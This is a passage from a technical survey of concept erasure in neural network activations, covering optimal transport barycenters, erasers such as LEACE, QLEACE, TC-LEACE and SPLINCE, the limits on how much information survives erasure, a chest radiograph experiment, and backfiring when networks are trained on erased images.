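The formula still applies to an eraser, even though an attacker responds to a fixed classifier and an eraser edits the activations before the probe is trained. The eraser can move both activations in every close pair to their midpoint, and no probe can separate identical activations, however it is trained. No eraser that respects the cap can do better, because it can only merge activations that start within 2β of each other.

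For normal classes with equal covariances, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best edit shifts each class by a constant and that a linear probe is then the best probe. On the wide pair, a cap of β leaves an accuracy of Φ(1 − β). Partial transport is therefore optimal for this pair. Moving every activation by 0.5 leaves 69.1% accuracy, and no edit under the same cap leaves less. On the narrow pair, any edit under a cap of 0.9 leaves practically perfect accuracy. Random repair cannot help because it would have to move some activations by about 1, which is more than the cap allows.

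In more than one dimension, the best shift need not point straight from one class mean to the other. Suppose the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the variances in the two coordinates are 4 and 1, and the cap is 0.5. Moving the classes directly toward each other leaves an accuracy of 76.5%. The best shift leaves 74.9%, because it moves them more along the second coordinate, where the smaller variance makes the difference between the classes easier to read. If the cap applies to each coordinate separately and the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances, the best edit removes every mean shift smaller than β and reduces the larger ones by β.

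Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the bound for images, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs more than 2β apart, and found the matching with the fewest marked pairs. The same procedure would work on recorded activations. Reducing accuracy to chance took a much larger cap for CIFAR-10's colour photographs than for the simpler images in the other two datasets. Neural networks trained to resist attacks made more errors than the bound requires, and the gap widened as the cap grew. A trained classifier can thus fail well before the class information is gone. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives more such bounds, including explicit ones for attackers with a distance cap in high dimensions.

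### Which distance to charge

Squared Euclidean distance weights every direction in activation space equally, but a different weighting may suit the purpose better. A general form is ‖v‖²_M = vᵀMv, where M is a positive semidefinite matrix that sets how heavily movement in each direction counts.

For linear erasure, the choice of M makes no difference. *LEACE* proves that one affine eraser minimises the mean squared edit for every such M. This is because linear guardedness requires each coordinate of X', separately and in any coordinate system, to have zero correlation with the label. The best replacement for a coordinate is the closest affine function of X that meets this condition. Changing M changes the weights in the total but not the best replacement for each coordinate.

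Full erasure cannot be solved one coordinate at a time, because independence constrains all the coordinates jointly. In the earlier example with four clusters, the two coordinates reveal gender only together. The smallest edit therefore depends on M.

Two normal distributions show the dependence. Both have mean 0. The first has variances 4 and 1 and no correlation, and the second has the same elongated shape turned by 45 degrees, which gives it variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5. Their covariance matrices do not commute, meaning that multiplying them in the other order gives a different result. Between such distributions the optimal map is a matrix, for which Xu and Strohmer quote a formula. Under Euclidean distance it is

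A = [0.77, 0.33; 0.33, 1.44],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now make squared moves along the first coordinate four times cheaper. The optimal map becomes

A' = [0.72, 0.66; 0.17, 1.55].

Both maps carry the first distribution exactly onto the second, but they send individual activations to different places. The point (2, 0) goes to (1.55, 0.66) under A and to (1.44, 0.33) under A'. A' shifts more of the movement into the coordinate that M weights less. Its mean squared Euclidean displacement is therefore higher than A's (1.17 compared with 0.94), but its transport cost under M is lower (0.60 compared with 0.71). The barycenter also changes with the norm, so an eraser that is optimal for one norm can waste a fifth of its edit budget under another. The maps would agree if both covariances and M had the same axes, because each axis would then be a separate one-dimensional problem.

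One natural alternative to Euclidean distance is whitened distance, also called Mahalanobis distance, with M equal to the inverse covariance of the activations. It does not depend on the units of each coordinate, and it gives more weight to moves in low-variance directions. If we use the covariance within classes rather than the overall covariance, transport cost directly measures leakage in one important case. For two equally common normal classes that share a covariance matrix, let C be the cost of full erasure in this norm. The best accuracy in predicting the class is then Φ(√C) before any edit and Φ((1 − t)√C) after partial transport. The wide pair has C = 1 and the narrow pair has C = 10,000, so this distance distinguishes two cases that Euclidean distance treats as equal. When the classes have different covariances, no single matrix gives this relation between cost and accuracy.

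Whitened distance heavily penalises changes to a direction with little variance, even though that direction may be irrelevant to the model. If the aim is to preserve behaviour, the edit should be measured by its effect on the model's output instead. *LEACE* suggests treating M as a local approximation to a divergence between the original and edited activations, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If this divergence were applied to the model's predictions before and after the edit, changing a direction would add to the transport cost only if later layers respond to it. An eraser could then set the directions they ignore to a constant, and the transport cost of full erasure would come only from the remaining directions.

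The approximation holds for small edits, and full erasure may need large ones. The right M also varies between activations, since a model may be sensitive to a direction in one context but not in another. The result that covers all norms at once assumes a single fixed M, so when M varies, even linear erasure no longer has one solution that works for every choice of M. An edit that is small under M may also produce an activation unlike those the model normally produces, which is why the eraser MANCE restricts edits to natural activations.

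## How much useful information survives full erasure

The size of an edit measures how far activations move, not how much information they lose. Adding 100 to every activation gives a mean squared edit of 10,000 but loses no information, because subtracting 100 undoes it. Rounding every activation to two decimal places hardly moves it but permanently loses the remaining digits. So moving activations to the barycenter, which is the smallest edit that fully erases the concept, need not keep the most information.

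### Reading the edited activation with the label

In their work on machine unlearning, Xu and Strohmer prove that the barycenter edit loses no information for someone who also knows the label. If every class has a density, the optimal map T_z from class z to the barycenter is invertible, apart from a set of probability zero. Anyone who has X' and Z can then compute the original activation as T_Z⁻¹(X'). In the example with standard deviations of 1 for women and 3 for men, the edit doubles the women's activations and multiplies the men's by two thirds, so an edited value of 2 was originally 1 for a woman and 3 for a man.

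No full erasure can do better by this standard, because every eraser computes its output from X and Z, and the barycenter edit lets us recover both. This holds for any outcome Y we might want to predict from X' and Z, and for several measures of success, including the remaining uncertainty about Y and the squared error of the best prediction.

Xu and Strohmer count the label as known for a reason. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between two variables, the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and I(A; B | C) for the same quantity when C is already known. Then

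I(Y; X') = I(Y; X' | Z) + I(Z; X') − I(Z; X' | Y).

The term I(Z; X') measures leakage. If we scored an eraser by I(Y; X') alone, leaking the concept could raise its score whenever Y and Z are related.

The proof requires only that each barycenter map is invertible and that all of them produce the same distribution. Any other maps with these properties retain just as much information. For the same pair of classes, suppose we multiply the women's activations by −2 instead of 2. The women's edited activations still follow N(0, 4), so the erasure is still full. Anyone who knows the label can still undo it, but the mean squared edit rises from 1 to 5.

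The two edits leave different amounts of information for someone who doesn't know the label. Suppose the label is gender, and a positive activation means "surgeon" and a negative one "teacher" for women and men alike. The barycenter edit preserves the sign, so X' alone still gives the profession. After the flipped edit, a positive value means "teacher" for a woman and "surgeon" for a man. If there are equal numbers of women and men, X' alone gives no information about the profession.

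The barycenter is sometimes the worse choice for this reader. If female surgeons had negative activations and male surgeons positive ones, the reader could recover the profession without the label after the flipped edit but not after the barycenter edit. Small edits help when nearby activations mean the same thing in both classes, which is plausible for neural networks, though no theorem about transport guarantees it.

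### The most that X' alone can retain

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* asks how much a fully erased activation can reveal about the original when nobody supplies the label. It assumes that X takes finitely many values. Write H(X) for the entropy of X, the average number of bits needed to specify it. The information that X' carries about X and Z together splits in two ways:

I(X'; X) + I(X'; Z | X) = I(X'; Z) + I(X'; X | Z).

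If the eraser sees only the activation, I(X'; Z | X) is zero. Under full erasure, I(X'; Z) is zero too. This leaves

I(X'; X) = I(X'; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z),

with equality exactly when X' and Z together determine X, the same condition that makes an edit optimal for Xu and Strohmer.

The unavoidable loss is H(X) − H(X | Z), which equals I(X; Z). For a concept with two values this is at most one bit, however many dimensions the activation has. For the 28 professions in Bias in Bios it is at most 4.8 bits. These are small amounts, but the number of bits lost doesn't tell us what information they carried. The doubled and flipped edits above both leave one bit of doubt about the original activation, but only one of them preserves the profession.

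The paper sets two conditions for reaching the limit. No activation can occur in more than one class, and the class distributions must be permutations of each other, meaning that the classes have the same number of possible activations and the same list of probabilities. The perfect erasure function then matches activations of equal probability across classes and sends each matched group to its own output. The function needs no label because the classes don't overlap, so each activation determines its class.

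Pairings that require edits of different sizes can retain the same amount of information. Suppose one class has the values 1, 2, 6 and the other has 3, 5, 7, all equally likely. There are six ways to pair the two classes, and moving each pair to its midpoint gives full erasure every time. Five of the six pairings retain log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of the original 2.58. The other retains less because it joins 2 with 7 and 6 with 3, which have the same midpoint, 4.5. Among the five, optimal transport selects the sorted pairing, which has the smallest mean squared edit, 1.17. The reverse pairing, which joins 1 with 7, has a mean squared edit of 4.5.

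When the class distributions are not permutations of each other, the paper's method maps them to a common distribution using randomized couplings with as little entropy as possible. Finding a minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, so the method uses a greedy algorithm that comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. The candidates for the common distribution are each class's own distribution and the result of a numerical search.

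The paper states that unequal distributions cannot reach the limit. That is true of deterministic maps, but a randomized map with enough possible outputs can reach it. Suppose women have two activations with probabilities ½ and ½, and men have two others with probabilities ¾ and ¼. Let the output take three values, a, b and c, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼:

- The women's first activation always goes to a, and a coin toss sends the second to b or c.
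- The men's common activation goes to a two thirds of the time and otherwise to b. Their rare activation goes to c.

Both classes now have the same output distribution, and the output together with the label identifies the original activation. With equal shares, the map retains 0.91 bits, which is the limit. If the target is either class's own distribution, the map retains at most 0.66 bits.

The assumption of finitely many activations is a more serious restriction. The paper justifies it with the example of word embeddings, which are finite in number because English has finitely many words. For activations with a density, H(X | Z) is infinite, so the limit imposes no constraint. In a recorded sample where every activation occurs once and the classes have equal size, even a random pairing reaches the limit, although it gives no sensible rule for new inputs.

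In the paper's synthetic tests, the method left no measurable leakage and reached the limit when the classes had matching distributions, but stayed below the limit when they didn't. Linear erasers such as LEACE retained a lot of information but leaked the concept, while two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, removed the concept along with much of the other information. The tests on real data involved erasing gender from word embeddings and religion from embeddings of online comments. In these tests, the method leaked much less than the alternatives and retained about as much information as the nonlinear ones. These results are less conclusive because the method had to estimate densities in up to 3,072 dimensions, and retained information was estimated indirectly from a regression network's error in reconstructing the original embeddings.

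### Exact reconstruction as a certificate

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* turns the condition for equality into a training method. An encoder computes X' from X, and a decoder reconstructs X from X' and the label Z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for dependence between X' and Z. By the theorem, if the reconstruction is exact and X' is independent of Z, then X' retains as much information about X as any deterministic function of X that is independent of Z.

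The proof is short given the bound above. Exact reconstruction means X' and Z determine X, so I(X'; X) equals H(X | Z). As in *Fundamental Limits*, the entropy argument applies to discrete activations. The theorem describes the ideal end point of training without guaranteeing that training reaches it, but an approximate version covers imperfect reconstruction.

The paper also assumes an activation is a one-to-one function of the concept Z and some remaining content U, and that U is independent of Z. Under these assumptions, the retained information equals H(U), so erasure removes only the concept.

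A variable U of this kind is easy to find if the classes have densities and don't overlap. Each activation's barycenter position is one such variable, because it is independent of Z and, together with Z, determines X. However, this position describes a biography relative to others of the same gender, and it may not be the content anyone wants to keep. Profession, for instance, is related to gender in the biographies, so it cannot be part of a U that is independent of gender.

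The paper also simulates a case where the assumption fails. The content has three coordinates, and the concept, which has four values, depends on the first coordinate with a strength from 0 to 1. After full erasure, a probe for the concept stayed near chance at every strength. Erasure removed only the part of the content that overlapped with the concept. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the first degraded gradually as the strength increased, with most of it surviving up to a strength of 0.5.

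### Tasks correlated with the concept

If a dataset has equally many women and men, with activations that follow N(−1, 1) for women and N(1, 1) for men, and the surgeons are exactly the people with positive activations, then 16% of the women and 84% of the men are surgeons. The original activation predicts the profession perfectly. The barycenter edit adds 1 to the women's activations and subtracts 1 from the men's, so a woman is a surgeon if her edited activation X' exceeds 1, and a man is a surgeon if his exceeds −1. Between −1 and 1, where 68% of the edited activations lie, all the men are surgeons and none of the women are, so someone who doesn't know the gender can only guess. The best accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 66%.

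No other full erasure does better, because a prediction based on X' alone must predict "surgeon" at the same rate r in both groups. If π_z is the share of surgeons in group z, the error rate in that group is at least |π_z − r|. When the groups are the same size, the average error is at least |β|/2, where β = π₁ − π₀ is the association between profession and gender. Here that minimum is 34%. Xu and Strohmer's theorem implies that also using gender as an input would restore perfect accuracy, but the predictions would then depend on gender again.

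The edited activation also reveals gender to anyone who knows the profession. A surgeon with an X' of 0 must be a man, because every female surgeon has an X' above 1. He and colleagues prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. Let the task label Y and the concept Z each have two values, and let s be any score computed from X'. Suppose that s reveals nothing about Z beyond what Y already does, so that s is independent of Z among people with the same Y. For any set A of scores, let h_y be the probability that s falls in A when Y = y. Then

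P(s in A | Z = z) = h₀ + π_z(h₁ − h₀),

and the two groups differ by β(h₁ − h₀). Full erasure requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, h₁ must equal h₀ for every set A, so the score is useless for predicting Y.

When the task and the concept are unrelated, β is zero and the two requirements can both hold, but full erasure doesn't guarantee the second. An example from He and colleagues uses exclusive or (XOR). Let Y and Z be independent fair coin tosses, and let X' be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. X' alone gives no information about Z, but X' and Y together determine it. Similarly, after the flipped edit, the sign of X' reveals a person's gender only when the profession is known.

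Demographic parity allows leakage among people who share a task label. If the goal is privacy, however, an attacker may well know that label, and the leakage then discloses private information.

### The linear version and two responses to it

The same argument applies to linear guardedness, with averages in place of probabilities. Suppose that in both concept groups, a linear classifier's average score is higher by d for people with Y = 1 than for people with Y = 0. A share π_z of group z has Y = 1, so if people with the same Y had the same average score in both groups, the groups' overall averages would differ by βd. Linear guardedness requires the overall averages to be equal, so among people with the same Y, the average score must be lower by βd in the group with Z = 1.

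This shift makes it harder to tell people with Y = 1 and Z = 1 from people with Y = 0 and Z = 0. If scores are normal with standard deviation 1 in all four combinations of Y and Z, the chance of ranking such a pair correctly after the shift is Φ((1 − β)d/√2). With d = 2 and β = 0.77, the shift lowers this chance from 92% to 63%. People with Y = 1 and Z = 0 become easier to tell from people with Y = 0 and Z = 1, but such pairs are rarer when β is positive.

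*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a linear eraser that equalises the class means while leaving the covariance between the activation and the task label unchanged. Among the linear edits that do both, SPLINCE has the smallest mean squared size. Suppose the activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, its covariance with the concept is proportional to (1, 0), and its covariance with the task is proportional to (1, 1). LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), which reduces the task covariance to (0, 1). SPLINCE maps it to (x₂, x₂), which keeps the task covariance at (1, 1) but doubles the mean squared edit from 1 to 2.

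Both outputs contain only x₂, so a new linear classifier trained on either can make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that remove the same directions, if training uses no regularisation and has a unique solution. SPLINCE can therefore help when later layers stay frozen, as in experiments on a language model, or when the new classifier is regularised. Because it keeps both linear guardedness and a linear task signal, it must leave some linear leakage among people with the same Y, so the conflict remains.

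He and colleagues give up overall guardedness instead. Their eraser, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), equalises the concept groups' means separately within each task class. It uses the LEACE formula, but P now projects onto two directions, the whitened mean differences between the concept groups for Y = 0 and for Y = 1. The eraser needs the Y and Z labels only during fitting. The remaining covariance between X' and Z comes entirely from the association between Y and Z.

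A transport version would move the concept groups within each task class to that class's barycenter. By the earlier derivation, this is the smallest edit that makes X' independent of Z within every task class. However, He and colleagues tested only linear erasers. The transport version would also need the task label of every new input, which is usually what a classifier is supposed to predict.

### Chest tubes and faces

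He and colleagues measured the conflict on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others, so β was about 0.77. The activations came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs.

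The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the last row, the attacker knew the diagnosis, and the AUROC compares only patients with the same diagnosis.

| What the classifier predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
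| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176. About 73% of this loss came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one, which are the comparisons the forced shift harms. The neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, because nonlinear patterns still carried information about the diagnosis. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, and leakage among patients with the same diagnosis changed little. SPLINCE differed from LEACE by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers, as the theorem predicts.

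After LEACE, the attacker could still tell treated from untreated patients with the same diagnosis, which a common privacy check would miss. The check compares the attack on all patients with a prediction of the tube from the diagnosis alone. The attack reached an AUROC of only 0.804 after LEACE, while the diagnosis alone reaches 0.886, so the check would suggest that the activations reveal nothing extra.

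Much of that leakage arises because neither eraser guards against nonlinear attackers. To isolate the part that the linear argument predicts, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same activations they then released, which removes sampling error from the guarantee, and attacked the erased activations with logistic regression. They found a small amount of unavoidable linear leakage. Within the two diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

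To vary the association, they tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. The pairs had |β| between 0 and 0.684, and the activations came from four image models. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label reached an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, and kept 92% to 97% of their original advantage over chance. Linear task probes lost an average of only 0.011 to 0.014 from comparisons across concept groups, but 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. A formula based on the forced shift predicted this loss from the unedited activations with an average error of about 0.003.

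TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the third of pairs that were strongly associated, and made almost no difference in the rest. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from the strongly associated pairs, and mainly from a single medical pair in which each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax.

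## Matching means and covariances: the case with a formula

In one dimension, averaging quantiles gives the barycenter. Activations have hundreds of dimensions, where there is usually no formula for the barycenter or the maps to it. Normal distributions are the main exception, because each is fully determined by its mean and covariance matrix. For classes that are not normal, the same formulas give the smallest edit that equalises their means and covariances, and a lower limit on the size of the edit needed to erase the concept fully.

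### Transport between normal distributions

For two normal distributions N(m₀, Σ₀) and N(m₁, Σ₁),

W2² = ‖m₀ − m₁‖² + tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ denotes the matrix square root. The first term is the cost of aligning the means and the second is the cost of aligning the spreads. In one dimension the second term reduces to (s₀ − s₁)², the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the two covariance matrices have the same axes, it is the sum of these squared differences over the axes.

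When Σ₀ is invertible, the optimal map is affine:

T(x) = m₁ + A(x − m₀), with A = Σ₀^(−½) (Σ₀^½ Σ₁ Σ₀^½)^½ Σ₀^(−½).

Multiplying out AΣ₀A gives Σ₁, so the map produces the right covariance. Many other matrices do too, but A is the only one that is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. That makes T the gradient of a convex function, and therefore optimal. A more familiar method is to whiten the activations with Σ₀^(−½) and then multiply by Σ₁^½. In the earlier example, one distribution has variances 4 and 1, and the other is the same shape turned by 45 degrees. The mean squared displacement there is 1.00 with this method and 0.94 with A.

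### Finding the barycenter's covariance

The barycenter of normal classes is also normal. Its mean m̄ is the weighted average of the class means. If the class covariances are invertible, its covariance S is the only positive definite solution of

S = sum over z of p_z (S^½ Σ_z S^½)^½.

S appears on both sides, so the equation does not give it directly. Let A_z be the matrix that carries N(0, S) to N(0, Σ_z). The equation holds exactly when the weighted average of the A_z is the identity matrix, which means that each point of the barycenter is the weighted average of the points that the A_z map it to in the classes.

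Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, turn this condition into an algorithm:

1. Start with any positive definite guess for S, such as the identity matrix.
2. Compute the matrix that carries the current guess to each class, and let H be the weighted average of these matrices.
3. Replace S with HSH and return to step 2.

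Each round lowers the weighted sum of squared distances to the classes by at least the squared W2 distance between the old guess and the new one, and the guesses converge to the barycenter.

If all the class covariances have the same axes, one round from the identity matrix gives the exact answer, which is the square of the averaged square roots. With only two classes no iteration is necessary, because the barycenter lies partway along a single transport map and S = (p₀I + p₁A)Σ₀(p₀I + p₁A). According to *Fixed-point iterations for several dissimilarity measure barycenters in the Gaussian case* (2022), two is the only number of distributions with a general closed form. For the pair turned by 45 degrees, with equal weights, this formula gives

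S = [3.17, 0.79; 0.79, 1.59].

A single round of the algorithm from the identity matrix already gives [3.13, 0.75; 0.75, 1.63].

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,000 random sets of matrices for each combination of matrix size and number of matrices. It took an average of 6.8 rounds for two 2 × 2 matrices, 31.8 for two 50 × 50 matrices, and only 13.5 for twenty 50 × 50 matrices. An older method, which repeatedly inserts the current guess into the right-hand side of the equation for S, needed 185.5 rounds for two 50 × 50 matrices.

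Once we have S, the edit cost of moving normal classes to their barycenter is

sum of p_z‖m_z − m̄‖² + sum of p_z tr Σ_z − tr S.

Suppose two equally common classes have the same mean, with covariances diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1), where diag lists the variances of uncorrelated coordinates. The standard deviations are 1 and 2 in the first class and 2 and 1 in the second. They average to 1.5 in both coordinates, so the barycenter covariance is diag(2.25, 2.25). The average trace of the class covariances is 5 and the trace of the barycenter covariance is 4.5, so the edit moves activations by a mean squared distance of 0.5. The map for the first class multiplies the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.75, and the map for the second class does the reverse.

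Using the pooled covariance diag(2.5, 2.5) as the target leaves the covariance of the whole dataset unchanged, but it raises the mean squared change to the activations to about 0.513, which is 2.6% above the minimum. This excess grows as the classes become more different, but for two equally common classes with equal means and shared axes it never exceeds about 17%.

### QLEACE

In the example with covariances diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1), LEACE changes nothing because the means are equal. Yet a probe that checks whether x₁² exceeds x₂² identifies the class 70% of the time if the classes are normally distributed. Quirke and Belrose extend linear guardedness to probes like this one, whose scores are polynomials in the coordinates.

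The average score of a polynomial probe of degree N depends only on the moments up to order N, which are the averages of products of up to N coordinates. If these moments are the same in every class, so is the probe's average score, and by the earlier argument for linear probes, no such probe beats the best constant guess under a convex loss. Conversely, if no such probe beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy, these moments must be the same in every class. The proof is the same as for linear probes, with products of coordinates in place of single coordinates.

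For quadratic probes, the condition is that all classes have the same mean and covariance. QLEACE (quadratic LEACE) meets this condition with the smallest possible edit. It is label-aware and transforms each class z with the affine map that would carry N(m_z, Σ_z) to the normal barycenter N(m̄, S). Singh and colleagues used maps from the same family to steer language models, and fairness researchers use them to repair data.

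These maps are optimal even if the classes are not normal. For any coupling (X, Y), expanding the square gives

E‖X − Y‖² = ‖E[X] − E[Y]‖² + tr Cov(X) + tr Cov(Y) − 2 tr Cov(X, Y).

The right-hand side depends only on means and covariances, so any coupling has the same mean squared displacement as a normal pair with the same means and joint covariance. No coupling can therefore do better than the best coupling between normal distributions with those means and covariances. The affine map attains this minimum from any starting distribution, because its mean squared displacement also depends only on the starting mean and covariance. The remaining step is to choose the common mean and covariance, which is again the barycenter problem for normal distributions.

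The theorem about polynomial probes covers every degree, but QLEACE stops at degree two. Higher orders quickly become impractical because an activation with 768 coordinates has about 295,000 distinct second moments and 76 million distinct third moments.

For some concepts, removing the difference in means and the largest differences in covariance appears to be enough to erase them. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to activations from 13 language models and then deleted the two directions in which the class covariances differed most. A newly trained neural network probe for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was right 56.3% of the time on average, compared with 56.0% for a constant guess. Probes for gender and safety, however, still beat a constant guess by 14.8 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively. Deleting two directions doesn't make the covariances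 equal, so part of this leakage may be quadratic, but deleting more directions did not reduce it.

### A floor under the cost of full erasure

Full erasure makes the class distributions equal, and therefore also their means and covariances. QLEACE is the cheapest way to equalise those two, so its edit cost is a floor under the cost of full erasure:

cost of full erasure ≥ sum of p_z‖m_z − m̄‖² + sum of p_z tr Σ_z − tr S.

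This holds for classes of any shape with finite variance, and for both label-free and label-aware erasers. We can compute the floor from the class means and covariances alone. This is useful because computing exact Wasserstein distances is #P-hard in general (*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement*, 2021), so an efficient algorithm for every case is very unlikely. The floor comes from the Gelbrich bound, an inequality that bounds the W2 distance between two distributions from below by the formula for normal ones.

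The lower bound is exact when the QLEACE maps carry every class to the same distribution. They do this when the classes are normal, or when the classes are copies of one shape that differ only by a shift and a symmetric positive definite stretch. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues give the example of uniform distributions over ellipsoids, whose barycenter is uniform over another ellipsoid.

In other cases the floor may be close to the true cost or far below it. For the small samples 1, 2, 6 and 3, 5, 7, the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations are 2.16 and 1.63. The floor is then ¼(2² + 0.53²), or 1.07, compared with a true cost of 1.17. But if one class follows N(0, 1) and the other takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, both have mean 0 and variance 1. The floor is then zero and QLEACE changes nothing, although a probe can tell the classes apart perfectly. The true cost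 of full erasure is 0.10 if the classes are equally common. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that this moment-based distance is zero whenever the means and covariances agree, even if the distributions differ. The floor can therefore show that full erasure has a high cost, but not that it has a low one.

Stopping the algorithm early makes the computed floor too high, because the trace of S rises toward its final value after the first round. Sampling noise also raises the computed floor. Even if two classes have identical distributions, the covariances of finite samples from them will differ slightly, so the formula gives a positive floor.

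### Backfiring

An eraser that applies a different map to each class can make the label easier to read. For example, a pixel might be 1 half of the time in class A and a fifth of the time in class B, and 0 otherwise. If the classes are equally common, the best probe predicts the class from this pixel correctly 65% of the time.

QLEACE gives both classes a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.45. It maps class A's two pixel values to −0.10 and 0.80, and class B's to 0.125 and 1.25. No quadratic probe can then get a lower expected cross-entropy loss than a constant guess. But the two classes no longer share any values, so a probe that recognises the four values classifies every example correctly.

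Quirke and Belrose call this effect backfiring when a network learns to exploit it. They give a similar explanation for images. Every pixel has a minimum and a maximum brightness, so all images lie inside a cube. Class-specific affine maps turn this cube into a different parallelepiped for each class. This adds information about the label to the higher moments, even though the maps remove it from the first two, and a sufficiently expressive network can learn to tell the shapes apart.

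Full transport also uses the label, but it cannot backfire because it makes the edited distributions of the two classes identical. In the pixel example, it would send both classes to the values 0, ½ and 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This requires splitting some of the mass at a single value, and the transport cost is 0.075, compared with 0.025 for QLEACE.

Matching the means alone can backfire too. A blog post by EleutherAI, Quirke and Belrose's research group, derives a label-aware version of LEACE. For two equally common classes, it moves each class by half the difference between their means. This edit is generally smaller than LEACE's, but in preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The post suggests using this eraser mainly on the activations of a frozen model,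 which can't adapt to the traces of the label.

LEACE does not have this risk, because its output is a function of the activation X alone, and no function of X can contain more information about Z than X does.

Quirke and Belrose also tried two other ways to remove quadratic information. The first, ALF-QLEACE (approximate label-free QLEACE), starts with LEACE. It then finds the class whose covariance differs most from the average class covariance, deletes the direction in which the difference is largest, and repeats this with the updated covariances. It applies the same map to every input, so it cannot add information about the label, but it leaves some quadratic differences in place. Deleting every direction would remove these differences but would also erase all other information in the data.

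The gradient-based method treats the pixel values of the whole dataset as adjustable numbers and jointly reduces the differences between class means, the differences between class covariances, and the squared distance from the original images. It keeps pixel values within their permitted range, and people can still easily recognise the edited images. However, it produces only an edited dataset, not a map, so it cannot process new inputs.

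### Training networks on erased images

Quirke and Belrose tested the erasers on images instead of activations, and the concept they erased was the class that the networks had to learn. Earlier work suggested that neural networks learn means and covariances before more complex patterns, so the two researchers wanted to know whether networks could still learn the classes without these simple statistics. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFARNet, which contain photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

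On all three datasets they trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers, and LeNet, a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they also trained two modern image models, Swin Transformer V2 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt V2. They varied the width and depth of the networks and averaged the results over five random seeds.

Their main measure was prequential description length. To compute it, they trained a network on increasing amounts of data and recorded its cross-entropy loss on held-out images each time. The description length is the area under the resulting curve, so a higher value means the class is harder to learn.

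LEACE raised the description length and the final loss for every architecture and dataset, and the effect changed little with network size. In MLPs, QLEACE usually raised both more than LEACE did. In ConvNeXt and Swin models on CIFAR-10, QLEACE slowed early learning more than any other eraser, but after about 16 passes through the data the loss fell sharply and ended lower than for models trained on unedited images. This backfiring also occurred in all the two- and three-layer MLPs trained on CIFARNet, so it does not require a sophisticated architecture.

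The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after Quirke and Belrose rescaled each pixel and colour channel to mean zero and variance one. The numbers must be description lengths, although Quirke and Belrose label them in the caption as increases in description length. The increase for unedited images would be zero, but their values in the table are between 5 and 8.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient-based | QLEACE |
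|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE made the class about 60% harder for the MLP to learn, as measured by description length, but it cut the description length for ConvNeXt to a third. How well the edit hides the class therefore depends on the network. The gradient-based method raised the description length for all four networks. For the MLP, the increase was smaller than with QLEACE, and Quirke and Belrose suspect that some quadratic information survived the optimisation.

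Without the rescaling, ALF-QLEACE usually slowed learning less than LEACE did, even though LEACE is its first step. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting high-variance directions partly normalises the images, which makes training easier. If so, rescaling the pixels beforehand should remove this effect. It did for the MLP and LeNet, but ConvNeXt and Swin still had lower average values with ALF-QLEACE than with LEACE, and the Swin result varied widely between seeds.

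ConvNeXt learned slightly faster from the ALF-QLEACE images than from unedited ones. A label-free eraser cannot add information about the class, so a shorter description length may only mean that the data became easier to train on, not that the eraser leaked the label. That explanation is less plausible for QLEACE, where the drop in description length was far larger and the maps depend on the label.

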